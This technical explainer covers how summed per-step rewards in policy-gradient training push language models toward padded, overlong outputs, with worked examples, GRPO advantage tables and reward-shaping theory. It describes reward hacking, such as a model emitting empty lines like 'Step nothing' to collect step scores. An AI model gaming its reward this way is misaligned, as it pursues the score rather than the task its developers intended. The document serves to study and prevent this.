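# How length-dependent rewards push policy-gradient training toward overlong, degenerate outputs

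## Rewards, answer length and policy-gradient training

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function scores its behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models use it to improve mathematical reasoning, coding and general helpfulness. In some set-ups, each step of the output receives a small reward. If the average reward per step is positive, a model can raise its total reward just by making the output longer. Training may then produce answers that are full of padding or repetition, or that hit the length limit before they finish.

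Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) encountered this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, when they trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. The model received a bonus for a correct final answer and a score of up to 1 for each line of its reasoning. A second model, trained to recognise correct reasoning steps, supplied the line scores. The researchers hoped these scores would add guidance that a single bonus cannot give, but the outputs grew longer and contained more steps.

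One sample from that run answers a question about the tenth term of a number sequence. It opens with terse but sensible lines, such as "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98), and later produces empty ones, such as "Step ready" (0.12) and "Step nothing" (0.13). Because even the empty lines scored above zero, each one added to the total reward, which reached 146.42. The bonus for a correct answer was only 5, so the output must have run to well over a hundred lines. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the model solved 24.90% before training and 30.58% after training with the bonus alone. With the line scores added, it solved 11.16% after one pass through the data and fewer after later passes.

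That result came from a small model in 2024, but the pattern has appeared again since. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, it repeated identical critiques and its outputs became very long. The reward for the critiques rose while the reward for the final outcome fell. An earlier version of the reward measured only how much of the human critique the model covered. It did not penalize surplus critiques, so the model wrote far too many.

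### Episodes, policies and the decision to stop

An episode is one complete run of a task. At each point the system is in some state, and its policy assigns a probability to every action available there. Each action counts as one step. In a game, a step is a move. For a language model, researchers define a step as either a token (a word or piece of a word) or a whole line of reasoning.

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action as the next token, which is appended to form the new state. The end-of-sequence token closes the answer, and no further reward can arrive after it. *Stop Summation*, by Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), uses the same scheme with a line of reasoning as the action.

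Stopping is therefore an ordinary action, and training can raise or lower its probability like that of any other. Small changes in this probability can greatly change the length of the output. A model that stops with probability 5% at every step writes 20 steps on average. If training lowers that probability to 1%, the average rises to 100.

An episode can also end by truncation, when a maximum length cuts the output off before the model has ended it. *Hista and Numca* (2026) formally defines generation as finishing either at the end-of-sequence token or at this maximum length. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers set such limits to use their hardware efficiently. He adds that frequent truncation is a known way for training to fail, because a learned scorer rates unfinished text unpredictably. His remedy is to score only answers that contain the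 end-of-sequence token and to penalise the others.

### Three ways to score a whole output

The return is the total reward of an episode. Counted from step $t$ onward, it is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that are further off. Language-model training usually sets $\gamma = 1$, so a reward a thousand tokens ahead counts as much as the next one.

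A short output might have 5 sensible steps that score 0.8 each, while a long output for the same problem has the same 5 steps followed by 45 lines of filler that score 0.1 each.

If the reward is a sum over steps, the short output scores 4.0 and the long one 8.5, so the filler more than doubles the total even though the scorer gives it almost no credit. If the scorer rated the filler as highly as real work, at 0.8 per step, the long output would score 40. If the reward is an average over steps, the short output scores higher, at 0.8 compared with 0.17. If the reward is a single mark at the end, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both outputs score 1, provided the filler has not kept the model from reaching the right answer.

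Summing the rewards is the standard choice in reinforcement learning. Its weakness, as Cheng and colleagues point out, is that the range of possible totals grows with the number of steps. Whether the sum favours longer or shorter outputs depends on the per-step mean reward μ, which is the average reward that one more step earns. Any positive μ makes the sum favour longer outputs, and μ is 0.1 for the filler above.

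The sign of μ depends partly on convention. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the step reward as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct, so the reward is never positive. A line with a 90% chance of being correct gets a reward of 0.9 if the reward is the probability itself, but about −0.11 if it is the logarithm. The same probability estimate can therefore make an extra line raise or lower the total reward, depending on the scale.

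Averaging removes the simplest form of the problem but creates others. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) based 40% of the reward on the fraction of steps that a scorer marked correct and 60% on the scorer's verdict on the whole solution. The model began to split simple arithmetic into tiny operations. In one example, a solution grew from 19 steps early in training to 39 later. Adding easy steps reduces the penalty for an error, since one error leaves a fraction of 0.947 in 19 steps but 0.974 in 39. A different formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, led the model to pack entire solutions into a single step.

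A single score at the end of an answer does not directly reward the model for the number of steps, but it provides little information about which of several hundred tokens helped.

### From score to update

Policy-gradient training turns these scores into changes in the model. The basic method is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. In current notation it reads

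$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $J(\theta)$ is the policy's average return. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change in the parameters that increases a quantity fastest. The policy gives action $a_t$ probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ in state $s_t$, so the last factor is the direction that makes the sampled action more likely. $G_t$ is the return from that step onward, $b(s_t)$ is the baseline, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over episodes that the current policy produces. In practice, the trainer samples a batch of outputs, raises the probability of actions whose return exceeds the baseline, and lowers it for the rest.

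The baseline is a reference value, such as the average return of recent outputs. Subtracting it reduces noise in the update without changing the update on average, as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled action. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all actions sum to one, so equal credit for every action cancels out. Williams proved that with any such baseline the average update still points toward higher expected reward. The difference $G_t - b(s_t)$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action or answer scored than the baseline.

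If the baseline is 6.25, the average of the two summed scores above, the method gives the 50-step output an advantage of +2.25 and the 5-step output −2.25. Training then makes the padded output more likely and the clean one less likely. Subtracting the baseline shifts both scores by the same amount, so the 4.5-point difference caused by the filler remains.

When rewards come at every step, each action should get credit only for the rewards from its own step onward, as in the formula. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, explains that earlier rewards do not depend on the action and that including them only adds noise. The end-of-sequence token therefore gets no credit for later rewards, while a token that continues the answer gets credit for all the rewards that follow. If the only reward comes at the end, every action has the same return, whether or not earlier rewards are counted.

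### Comparing answers within a group

Many recent training runs take their baseline from a comparison between answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as a cheaper alternative to proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict returns. GRPO does without that network. The model writes $G$ answers to the same prompt, and answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

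$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. Every token of the answer then receives this one advantage.

Suppose a model writes four answers to one prompt. All four open with the same five sensible steps, scored 0.8 each, followed by 0, 5, 15 or 45 lines of filler, scored 0.1 each. The two shorter answers reach the right result, while the two longer ones stray from the problem and reach a wrong one.

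| Steps | Final answer | Advantage from one mark at the end | Sum of step scores | Advantage from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | +1.00 | 4.0 | −0.93 |
| 10 | right | +1.00 | 4.5 | −0.64 |
| 20 | wrong | −1.00 | 5.5 | −0.07 |
| 50 | wrong | −1.00 | 8.5 | +1.65 |

The marks have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives the third column. The sums have a mean of 5.625 and a standard deviation of about 1.75. Under the sum, training reinforces only the longest answer, and that answer is wrong. Both columns use the same advantage formula, so the difference comes entirely from the reward.

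The example treats the sum as a single reward for the answer. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a separate method for step scores. The trainer first normalises the scores across the group and then, for each token, adds up the normalised scores of the steps that follow.

### Where the rewards come from

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually by estimating the chance that the step is correct. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores every token that a student model writes, using the probability the teacher assigns to that token. A learned judge gives a whole answer a single score, and is often trained on pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. A right-or-wrong check compares the final result with a known solution or runs the model's code against test cases.

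How the scorer was trained can determine whether it detects padding. Gao and colleagues labelled steps automatically. They had another model finish the solution eight times from each step, and counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An unnecessary line does not prevent those attempts from succeeding, so the labels hold little information about whether the line was needed. For its reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the helpfulness scorer on answers of comparable length to keep it from favouring longer ones. The company used no learned scorer for reasoning tasks, because it had found that such scorers could be exploited in large training runs.

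Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated reward without doing what its designer wanted. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, attributes it to the difficulty of writing a reward function that captures the true objective. One example is a model that pads its answers to gain step scores.

### Useful length and length drift

Longer outputs are useful when they improve the task result. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, with rewards only for correct answers and correct format. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's answers still grew steadily longer over training, while its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Late in the run, the developers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped,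 which suggests the old cap had been cutting off work the model needed.

Length drift is growth in output length during training without a matching gain on the task. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports an example. The researchers directly rewarded longer responses to encourage richer reasoning in a model that answers questions about images. The responses grew substantially, but accuracy stayed about the same. A rise in answer length looks the same whether or not the model is improving at the task, and a rise in reward may too, so only a separate measure of task performance can distinguish length drift from real improvement.

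Useful length and length drift are not always easy to separate. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of "length inflation", its term for roughly the same thing as length drift. Learned judges may score verbose answers higher, and models then exploit this bias. Under right-or-wrong checks, models may write much longer chains of reasoning that only slightly improve the chance of a correct answer.

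Both of these sources lie in what the reward favors. The update rule, which converts advantages into parameter changes, can add its own pressure, for example by dividing each answer's loss by the answer's length, which introduces biases that Lambert describes. Outputs can therefore drift even when the reward does not favor length. To find the cause, an experimenter has to change either the reward or the update rule while holding the other fixed.

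## Theory: why a positive average reward per step favours longer outputs

If the average reward per step is $\mu$, an output of $T$ steps has an expected return of $\mu T$, which rises with length whenever $\mu$ is positive. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) describes the simplest case, in which every step gets the same reward. The goal is then to last as long as possible if the reward is positive, and to finish as soon as possible if it is negative. The argument is the same whether a step is a move, a token or a line of reasoning.

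This follows from the total reward alone. We need a little more work to find how fast training moves toward long outputs and what happens to the rest of the learning signal along the way.

### A policy that only decides when to stop

The following stopping model is an original illustration, not a published result. After every step, the policy stops with probability $p$ and otherwise takes another step. Nothing else about its behaviour can change. The mean length is then $L = 1/p$, and the average return is

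$$J = \mu L = \frac{\mu}{p}$$

Training adjusts a single parameter $\theta$, and a logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns it into the stopping probability: $p = 1/(1 + e^{\theta})$. It follows that $L = 1 + e^{\theta}$ and $dL/d\theta = L - 1$. Under gradient flow, which is gradient training with infinitely small updates, $\theta$ changes at the rate $dJ/d\theta = \mu(L-1)$. Length therefore changes at the rate

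$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{dL}{d\theta} \cdot \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \mu (L-1)^2$$

where $t$ now stands for training time. The square means that growth feeds on itself. Starting from a length $L_0$, the solution is

$$L(t) = 1 + \frac{L_0 - 1}{1 - \mu (L_0 - 1)\, t}$$

With μ = 0.01 and a starting length of 21, the mean length is 41 at $t = 2.5$ and 101 at $t = 4$. At $t = 5$ the denominator reaches zero and the predicted length diverges, so a real run would hit its length limit before then. Halfway to that point, the mean length has not quite doubled, so someone watching the run might see little wrong until late.

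The acceleration comes from the advantages. After any step, stopping earns nothing more, while continuing earns $\mu L$ on average. The average over both choices, weighted by how often the policy makes each, is $\mu(L-1)$. Continuing therefore has an advantage of $\mu$, and stopping has an advantage of $-\mu(L-1)$. In the example, the advantage of stopping is −0.2 at the start and −1.0 once the mean length is 101. As the mean length grows, each stop gives up more reward, so the update pushes harder against stopping.

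If μ is −0.01 instead, the mean length falls from 21 to 11 at $t = 5$ and to 5 at $t = 20$, then slowly approaches a single step. In this model, the decline slows over time, whereas growth under a positive μ speeds up.

The model assumes that every step earns the same μ on average, that μ stays constant during training, and that the stopping probability does not depend on what the policy has written. None of these assumptions holds for a language model. For example, filler may score lower than real work, so μ can fall as outputs grow. This simplified model therefore cannot predict when output length will explode in practice, but its conclusion that training favours longer outputs still applies in more complex settings as long as additional steps earn a positive reward on average.

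### How length crowds out quality

Policy-gradient training learns from differences between returns. Some of these differences arise because one output has better steps than another, and some arise only because it has more of them. Suppose that step rewards are independent of each other and of the length, with mean μ and variance σ². A standard identity for sums with a random number of terms gives the variance of the return $R$ as

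$$\text{Var}(R) = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[T] + \mu^2\, \text{Var}(T)$$

The first term comes from variation in the rewards of individual steps and grows in proportion to mean length. The second comes from variation in length. In the stopping model, $\text{Var}(T) = L(L-1)$, so the second term grows roughly with the square of mean length and eventually exceeds the first. The table uses μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, so the average reward is hard to detect from any single step.

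| Mean length | Share of variance due to length | Correlation between return and length | Share due to length if the standard deviation of length is half the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 0.40 | 5% |
| 200 | 67% | 0.82 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.95 | 71% |

At a mean length of 1,000 steps, the standard deviation of length is also about 1,000 steps, which corresponds to 100 in total reward. Variation in step rewards contributes a standard deviation of only about 32, so an output with better steps can easily receive less total reward than a longer one. The last column assumes that lengths vary less than in the stopping model, which makes the shares smaller but leaves the trend the same.

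The independence assumption needs the most care. Some outputs are better than others from start to finish, and those differences add up over the steps just as μ does. If each output's quality shifts all of its step rewards by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, length's share levels off at about a third instead of approaching 100%. The high figures in the table apply when quality varies from step to step within an output.

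When all outputs have the same length, $\text{Var}(T)$ is zero and the length term vanishes. This happens when a task has a fixed number of steps, or when training has driven every output to the length limit. In the second case, the training signal no longer favours longer outputs, but the step rewards don't favour shorter ones either.

Group-relative training divides returns by their standard deviation. This rescales both parts equally, so the shares in the table don't change, but it fixes the overall standard deviation at 1. The part that comes from the rewards of individual steps therefore shrinks as outputs lengthen, from a standard deviation of 0.92 at a mean length of 20 to 0.30 at 1,000.

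Normalisation also changes the pace. In the stopping model with a large group, $\theta$ now rises at the rate

$$\frac{\mu(L-1)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 L + \mu^2 L(L-1)}}$$

which never exceeds 1. Length can then grow exponentially at most, and it no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. The rate depends only on the ratio of μ to σ, however. If step scores are the only reward, multiplying all of them by 0.1 has no effect on the pressure at all.

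### Constants taken from the return and from each step

As the earlier example showed, subtracting a baseline from the returns does not reduce a padded output's lead. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, show that even a baseline that depends on the state and all earlier actions leaves the average update unchanged. This is because the baseline at any given point is the same for stopping and continuing. The advantages in the stopping model already subtract an ideal baseline, the exact average return from each point onward, and the advantage of stopping is still negative.

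Subtracting a constant from every step's reward has a quite different effect, because an output of $T$ steps then loses $T$ times that constant. The next table uses the four answers from the earlier example, where five sensible steps score 0.8 each and the filler after them scores 0.1 per line.

| Steps | Sum of scores | Sum minus the group mean | Sum after subtracting 0.5 per step | Sum after subtracting 0.9 per step |
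|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | −1.6 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | −1.1 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| 20 | 5.5 | −0.1 | −4.5 | −12.5 |
| 50 | 8.5 | +2.9 | −16.5 | −36.5 |

Subtracting the group mean does not change the ranking of the answers. A penalty of 0.5 per step reverses the ranking, because it lies between the score of a sensible step and the score of a filler line. A penalty of 0.9 is too large, because each sensible step then lowers the total by 0.1, and an answer that stopped after one step would score higher than all four.

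Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the two errors survival bias and termination bias. Survival bias is the incentive to prolong an episode when each step gives a positive reward, and termination bias is the incentive to end it by any available means when each step gives a negative reward. Correcting one bias can produce the other. According to *Beyond Token Length* (2025), penalties on the number of tokens can lead a language model to drop its reasoning entirely late in training.

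To set the right penalty per step, a developer has to know what useful and useless steps score, and these scores change during training. The version of GRPO for step scores, described earlier, adjusts the penalty automatically, because it subtracts the group's average step score from each step's score before adding them up. In the four answers, the average step scores 0.265, so each filler line counts as −0.165 before rescaling. The totals become +2.7, +1.9, +0.2 and −4.7, and the shortest answer gets the highest total. But if most of the group's text is filler, the average falls toward 0.1 and filler is barely penalised. Repeating a line that scores above the average also still raises an answer's total.

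Capping each step's score can also fail to remove the incentive for longer outputs. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes Clip, a method that caps the score at a threshold to prevent gains from repetition. With a cap of 0.5 alone, a line of filler that scores 0.1 would still add as much reward as before. The incentive to add filler disappears only if the capped score cannot be positive, for example because the method also subtracts the threshold.

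### Why a stopped episode is not neutral

Adding a positive constant $c$ to the reward at every step raises the total reward of a $T$-step output by $cT$. This favours longer outputs when lengths differ, but leaves the ranking unchanged when all outputs have the same length. The constant also doesn't change the ranking of policies in tasks that never end, because every policy collects it equally often.

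*Reward Centering* (2024) reports a test on a never-ending task in which an agent decides which jobs to admit to a set of servers. Adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but some of these shifts made an ordinary learning algorithm much slower. Subtracting the average reward removed the slowdown. The paper warns against doing this when episodes end. For example, in a grid where each move earns −1 until the agent reaches a goal, the best policy takes the shortest route. After centring, every move earns 0, so wandering forever scores the same as reaching the goal.

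The difference arises because, by convention, a finished episode receives zero reward from then on, which is worse than continuing if the average reward per step is positive and better if it is negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, identified this hidden assumption in imitation learning, where an agent is rewarded for resembling an expert. They treat the finished state as one the agent stays in, and learn a reward for being there. In the stopping model with a limit of $N$ steps, the equivalent is to give a stopped output a reward of μ for every step it did not use. Its expected total is then $\mu T + \mu(N - T) = \mu N$ whatever its length, so there is no incentive to make it longer or shorter.

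Kostrikov and colleagues also found that even rewards that can be positive or negative can bias episode length. Early in training, the expert and the untrained agent are easy to tell apart, so most of the agent's rewards are negative. The agent then often learns to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

### Discounting, length limits and averages

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, a run of $T$ steps is worth

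$$\mu\,\frac{1 - \gamma^T}{1 - \gamma}$$

on average, which can never exceed $\mu/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ the ceiling is 100μ, and an output collects half of that in its first 69 steps. Schulman and colleagues describe the effect as dropping rewards that lie much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. But the formula still rises with $T$, so continuing always has a positive value. In the stopping model, if each action gets credit for the discounted rewards that follow it, length grows exponentially instead of explosively. With μ = 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, it eventually doubles every 0.7 units of training time.

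When a task contains a loop that keeps giving reward, finishing is the better choice only if future rewards are heavily discounted. Jena and colleagues calculate that, in an idealised imitation task, looping is at least as good as finishing when the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0.618, which is well below the values in common use.

Discounting can even make padding more attractive. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 5 for a correct answer 500 steps away is worth $5 \times 0.99^{500}$, or about 0.03, at the current step. A filler line that scores 0.1 now is worth about three times as much.

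A length limit caps how long outputs can get but doesn't remove the incentive to lengthen them, since expected reward is highest for outputs that run to the limit. Average length can also hide how far outputs have shifted toward the limit. In the stopping model with a limit of 1,000 steps, if $p$ has fallen to 1 in 1,000, the limit cuts off 37% of outputs, but the observed average length is only 632 steps.

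How the trainer treats the cut-off point also matters. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) distinguish limits that belong to the task from limits used only for convenience in training. For the first kind, they include the remaining time in the agent's input. In one simulated control task, an agent trained without this information and without discounting learned to stay in place, where it collected a bonus for staying alive.

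When a time limit is only a training convenience, Pardo and colleagues add an estimate of the reward the agent would have earned after the cutoff. With this correction, a simulated robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. The correction is right when the aim is to keep going. For a language model with positive step rewards, it would credit a truncated answer for padding the model never wrote.

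A soft limit starts to penalise length shortly before the hard limit. *Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model of that name, uses such a penalty to signal that the cutoff is near. If every step earned a positive reward, the penalty would move the length that earns the most total reward from the hard limit to somewhere in the penalised zone. Training would still favour longer outputs up to that length.

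Averaging the step rewards removes the pressure from the stopping model completely, because the expected average is μ at every length. In real outputs, steps differ. If $T$ steps have an average score of $m$, one more step with score $r$ changes the average by

$$\frac{r - m}{T + 1}$$

With averaging, a new step raises the score only if its reward is above the average so far. If four steps average 0.9, a necessary fifth step with a score of 0.7 lowers the average to 0.86, so the model would score higher by leaving it out. A string of easy steps with high scores can still raise the average, which is consistent with the splitting of simple arithmetic that Rahman and colleagues observed. Scoring an output by its worst step, a method that comes up again in the language-model experiments, also avoids summing the rewards.

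### The reward still to come

The per-step mean is a convenient summary, but averaging over whole outputs can give the wrong sign for a particular decision. Schulman and colleagues state the rule that the policy gradient follows: the term for an action points toward a higher probability if and only if the action's advantage is positive. Where the choice is between stopping and continuing, continuing has a positive advantage exactly when

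$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward still to come if the output continues from } s] > \mathbb{E}[\text{reward for stopping at } s]$$

The left side assumes that the policy does not change. The right side is usually the bonus, if any, that the answer would earn as it stands. Neither side includes rewards from before $s$.

Suppose a model takes ten hard steps with a reward of −1 each, then finds a loop that gives 0.05 per step. After 100 steps in the loop, its total reward is −5 and its average is −0.045 per step. Each step in the loop still adds 0.05, while stopping adds nothing, so training will favour the loop even though the negative average seems to discourage length. The reverse can also occur. If the first ten steps give 1 each and every later step gives −0.1, a 30-step output has an average reward of 0.27 per step, but it should have stopped after ten.

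The condition also shows when padding can outweigh a correct answer. In the run by Gao and colleagues, the bonus for a correct answer was 5, and a line with no useful content, such as "Step nothing", scored 0.13. Adding 39 of these lines therefore earned more than a guaranteed bonus. A larger bonus would raise the number of lines needed, but with no length limit, some number would always be enough.

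Useful work can satisfy the same inequality. If a line of reasoning lowers reward by 0.2 but raises the chance of a bonus of 5 by ten percentage points, it raises expected reward by 0.3 overall. The policy gradient reinforces useful reasoning and filler in the same way, in proportion to their advantage.

In a neural network, decisions to continue at different points also share parameters, so rewarding a loop in one kind of answer may change when the model stops in another. The stopping model is the extreme case, with a single parameter shared by all decisions.

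### Potential-based shaping

A developer may want to keep step rewards to guide learning. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards can be added without changing which behaviour is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates their result with a short track. Every move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the end has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so each round trip earns 1. The agent can therefore collect more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

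The remedy is to charge for moving away as much as the designer pays for moving closer. A potential $\Phi(s)$ assigns a number to each state, such as an estimate of how promising it is, and the additional reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a policy is optimal with these added rewards if and only if it is optimal without them. The added rewards lower the expected return of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action remains the best. They also proved that no other form of added reward is guaranteed to keep the same optimal policies unless the designer knows something about the task's own rewards and transitions.

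On the track, the potential rises by 3 from each state to the next. A round trip then earns 2 going forward and loses 4 going back, for a total of −2, the same as in the original task. Without discounting, the potentials cancel in the same way around any loop, so $F$ adds nothing to the total reward of a path that returns to its starting state.

With discounting, the shaping reward for a single step can seem to encourage delay or failure even though the theorem holds. *Reward Machines* (2020) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.9$ in which an agent has to fetch coffee without breaking any decorations. After picking up the coffee, the agent receives an additional 0.1 for every step on which it makes no progress. If it collects these rewards forever, their discounted sum is $0.1/(1 - 0.9) = 1$. Ending the episode also adds 1, so the agent gains nothing by delaying. It receives this 1 even when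 the episode ends because it broke a decoration, to balance the shaping rewards it could have collected by continuing.

### Where the episode ends

The guarantee depends on the last state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaped rewards over an episode that ends after $N$ steps and obtains

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

where $U$ is the original return and $U_\Phi$ is the shaped one. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cannot affect their order. The final potential depends on where the agent stops, and can. In one of his examples, a goal with no reward has a potential of 1,000 and a goal that pays 100 has a potential of 10. The agent prefers the worthless goal whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99.

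His solution is to set $\Phi(s_N) = 0$ in the state where an episode ends, even if a time limit ended it. The same state can keep its usual potential in an episode that continues past it. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when a model learns the potential from data, the developer has to set the final potential to zero explicitly, because learning does not guarantee this.

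Müller and Kudenko point out that adding $c$ to every reward is the same as using the constant potential $c/(\gamma - 1)$. To keep the guarantee, this potential must return to zero at the end, which makes the additional reward for the last step $c/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $c$. With $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that additional reward is 10, the value of receiving 0.1 at that step and at every step after it. An ordinary constant shift adds only 0.1 at the last step, so an agent that ends its episode loses the later additions.

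For a language model, $\Phi$ could be a scorer's estimate of the probability that the partial answer will lead to a correct result. Without discounting, filler that leaves the estimate unchanged earns nothing, however long it is. A developer who forgets to set the final potential to zero adds $\Phi(s_N)$ to the return, which gives the model a reason to stop where the estimate is highest. This error adds at most 1 to the return and does not grow with length.

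It would be worse to subtract the potential from the reward of finished answers but not truncated ones, because an answer with a potential of 0.9 would then gain 0.9 by reaching the length limit instead of stopping.

Some remedies for padding use the same cancellation. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, describes Delta, a method from Gao and colleagues that builds each step's reward from the difference between adjacent step scores. These differences sum to the gap between the first and last scores, so repeated lines cannot accumulate reward. Whether the full guarantee applies depends on how Delta treats the final step.

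### What shaping gives up

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the only original reward comes at the goal and the final potential is zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same shaped return, however close they came. The paper's method keeps non-zero final potentials, giving up some of the guarantee for faster learning.

Schulman and colleagues show that the shaped rewards from a given state onward sum to the original return minus $\Phi(s)$. In policy-gradient training, shaping therefore acts only as a baseline. It can reduce noise, but it leaves the advantages unchanged and does not affect a comparison of whole returns within a group of responses to one prompt. Their own estimator discounts the shaped rewards more steeply, which reduces noise further but introduces some bias when the potential is inaccurate.

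In language-model training, the potential may change along with the policy. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on token-by-token estimates of length, and cautions that the standard guarantee does not apply directly when the potential changes. Müller and Kudenko, however, cite a proof that the best policy stays the same under changing potentials. In either case, the terms cancel within an answer as long as one frozen copy of the potential scores the whole answer.

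The theorem also requires the same discount $\gamma$ in the shaping term and in the return. *SHAPE* (2026) builds on potential-based shaping for reasoning steps but uses a discount that varies with length, so the theorem does not automatically apply. If the shaping term uses $\gamma = 0.99$ while the return has no discount, each intermediate state lowers the return by $(1 - \gamma)\Phi(s)$. At a potential of 0.8, that is 0.008 per step, or 4 over 500 steps, which is four times the reward for a correct answer if that reward is 1. With negative potentials, the same mismatch would add to the return at every step.

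## Theory: how the update rule adds or removes pressure on length

In this section, each step is a token, and the only reward is a right-or-wrong mark at the end of the answer. An extra token earns no reward of its own, so the pressure on length from summed step rewards disappears. Answers can still drift in length, because the trainer has to spread one advantage over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and some ways of doing this treat long and short answers differently.

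### Dividing the loss by answer length

GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer $i$, which all share the advantage $A_i$, and then over the $G$ answers in the group. Without the optional penalty for moving away from the original model, the objective $J$ is built from one term $J_i$ per answer:

$$J_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big), \qquad J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \cdots + J_G}{G}\right]$$

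Here $T_i$ is the length of the answer, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of a token divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function limits how far one batch can move that ratio from 1. Training maximises $J$, so the loss is $-J$. At the first update after the model writes its answers, every ratio equals 1, so each token has a weight of $A_i/T_i$, apart from the factor $1/G$ that all answers share.

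If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, training pushes each of its tokens down with a weight of 0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 when it has 1,000. If a right answer has an advantage of +1, training pushes each token up with the same weights.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this as a length bias. Right answers get larger updates when they are short, so training favors brevity among them, but wrong answers get smaller penalties when they are long, so training pushes them to become longer.

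Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer answer also has more tokens in the sum, so the numerator grows with the denominator. With division by length, the total weight in the example is indeed −1 for both wrong answers. But in the REINFORCE formula every token gets the full advantage, so the totals would be −100 and −1,000. Relative to that formula, division shrinks the longer answer's update ten times as much as the shorter one's.

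In the stopping model from the previous section, suppose that answers that have gone wrong have their own stopping probability and all have an advantage of −1. Without division, an answer of length $T$ pushes the parameter $\theta$ by $1 - T/L$, where $L$ is the mean length. The average push is zero, so the update puts no pressure on length in either direction.

When the update is divided by the answer's length $T$, the push from a wrong answer becomes $1/T - 1/L$, where $L$ is the mean length. At a mean length of 1,000, $1/L$ is 0.001, but the average of $1/T$ is about 0.0069 because short answers contribute most to the average. The average push is therefore positive, so wrong answers grow longer. The sign flips for right answers, so they get shorter.

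A measurement in *R²PO* (2026) fits this pattern. After 100 steps of GRPO, a model's wrong answers to school-level word problems grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while its right answers stayed at 212. The test had only 100 questions, and the model got only some of them wrong, so the 14-token increase could be due to chance.

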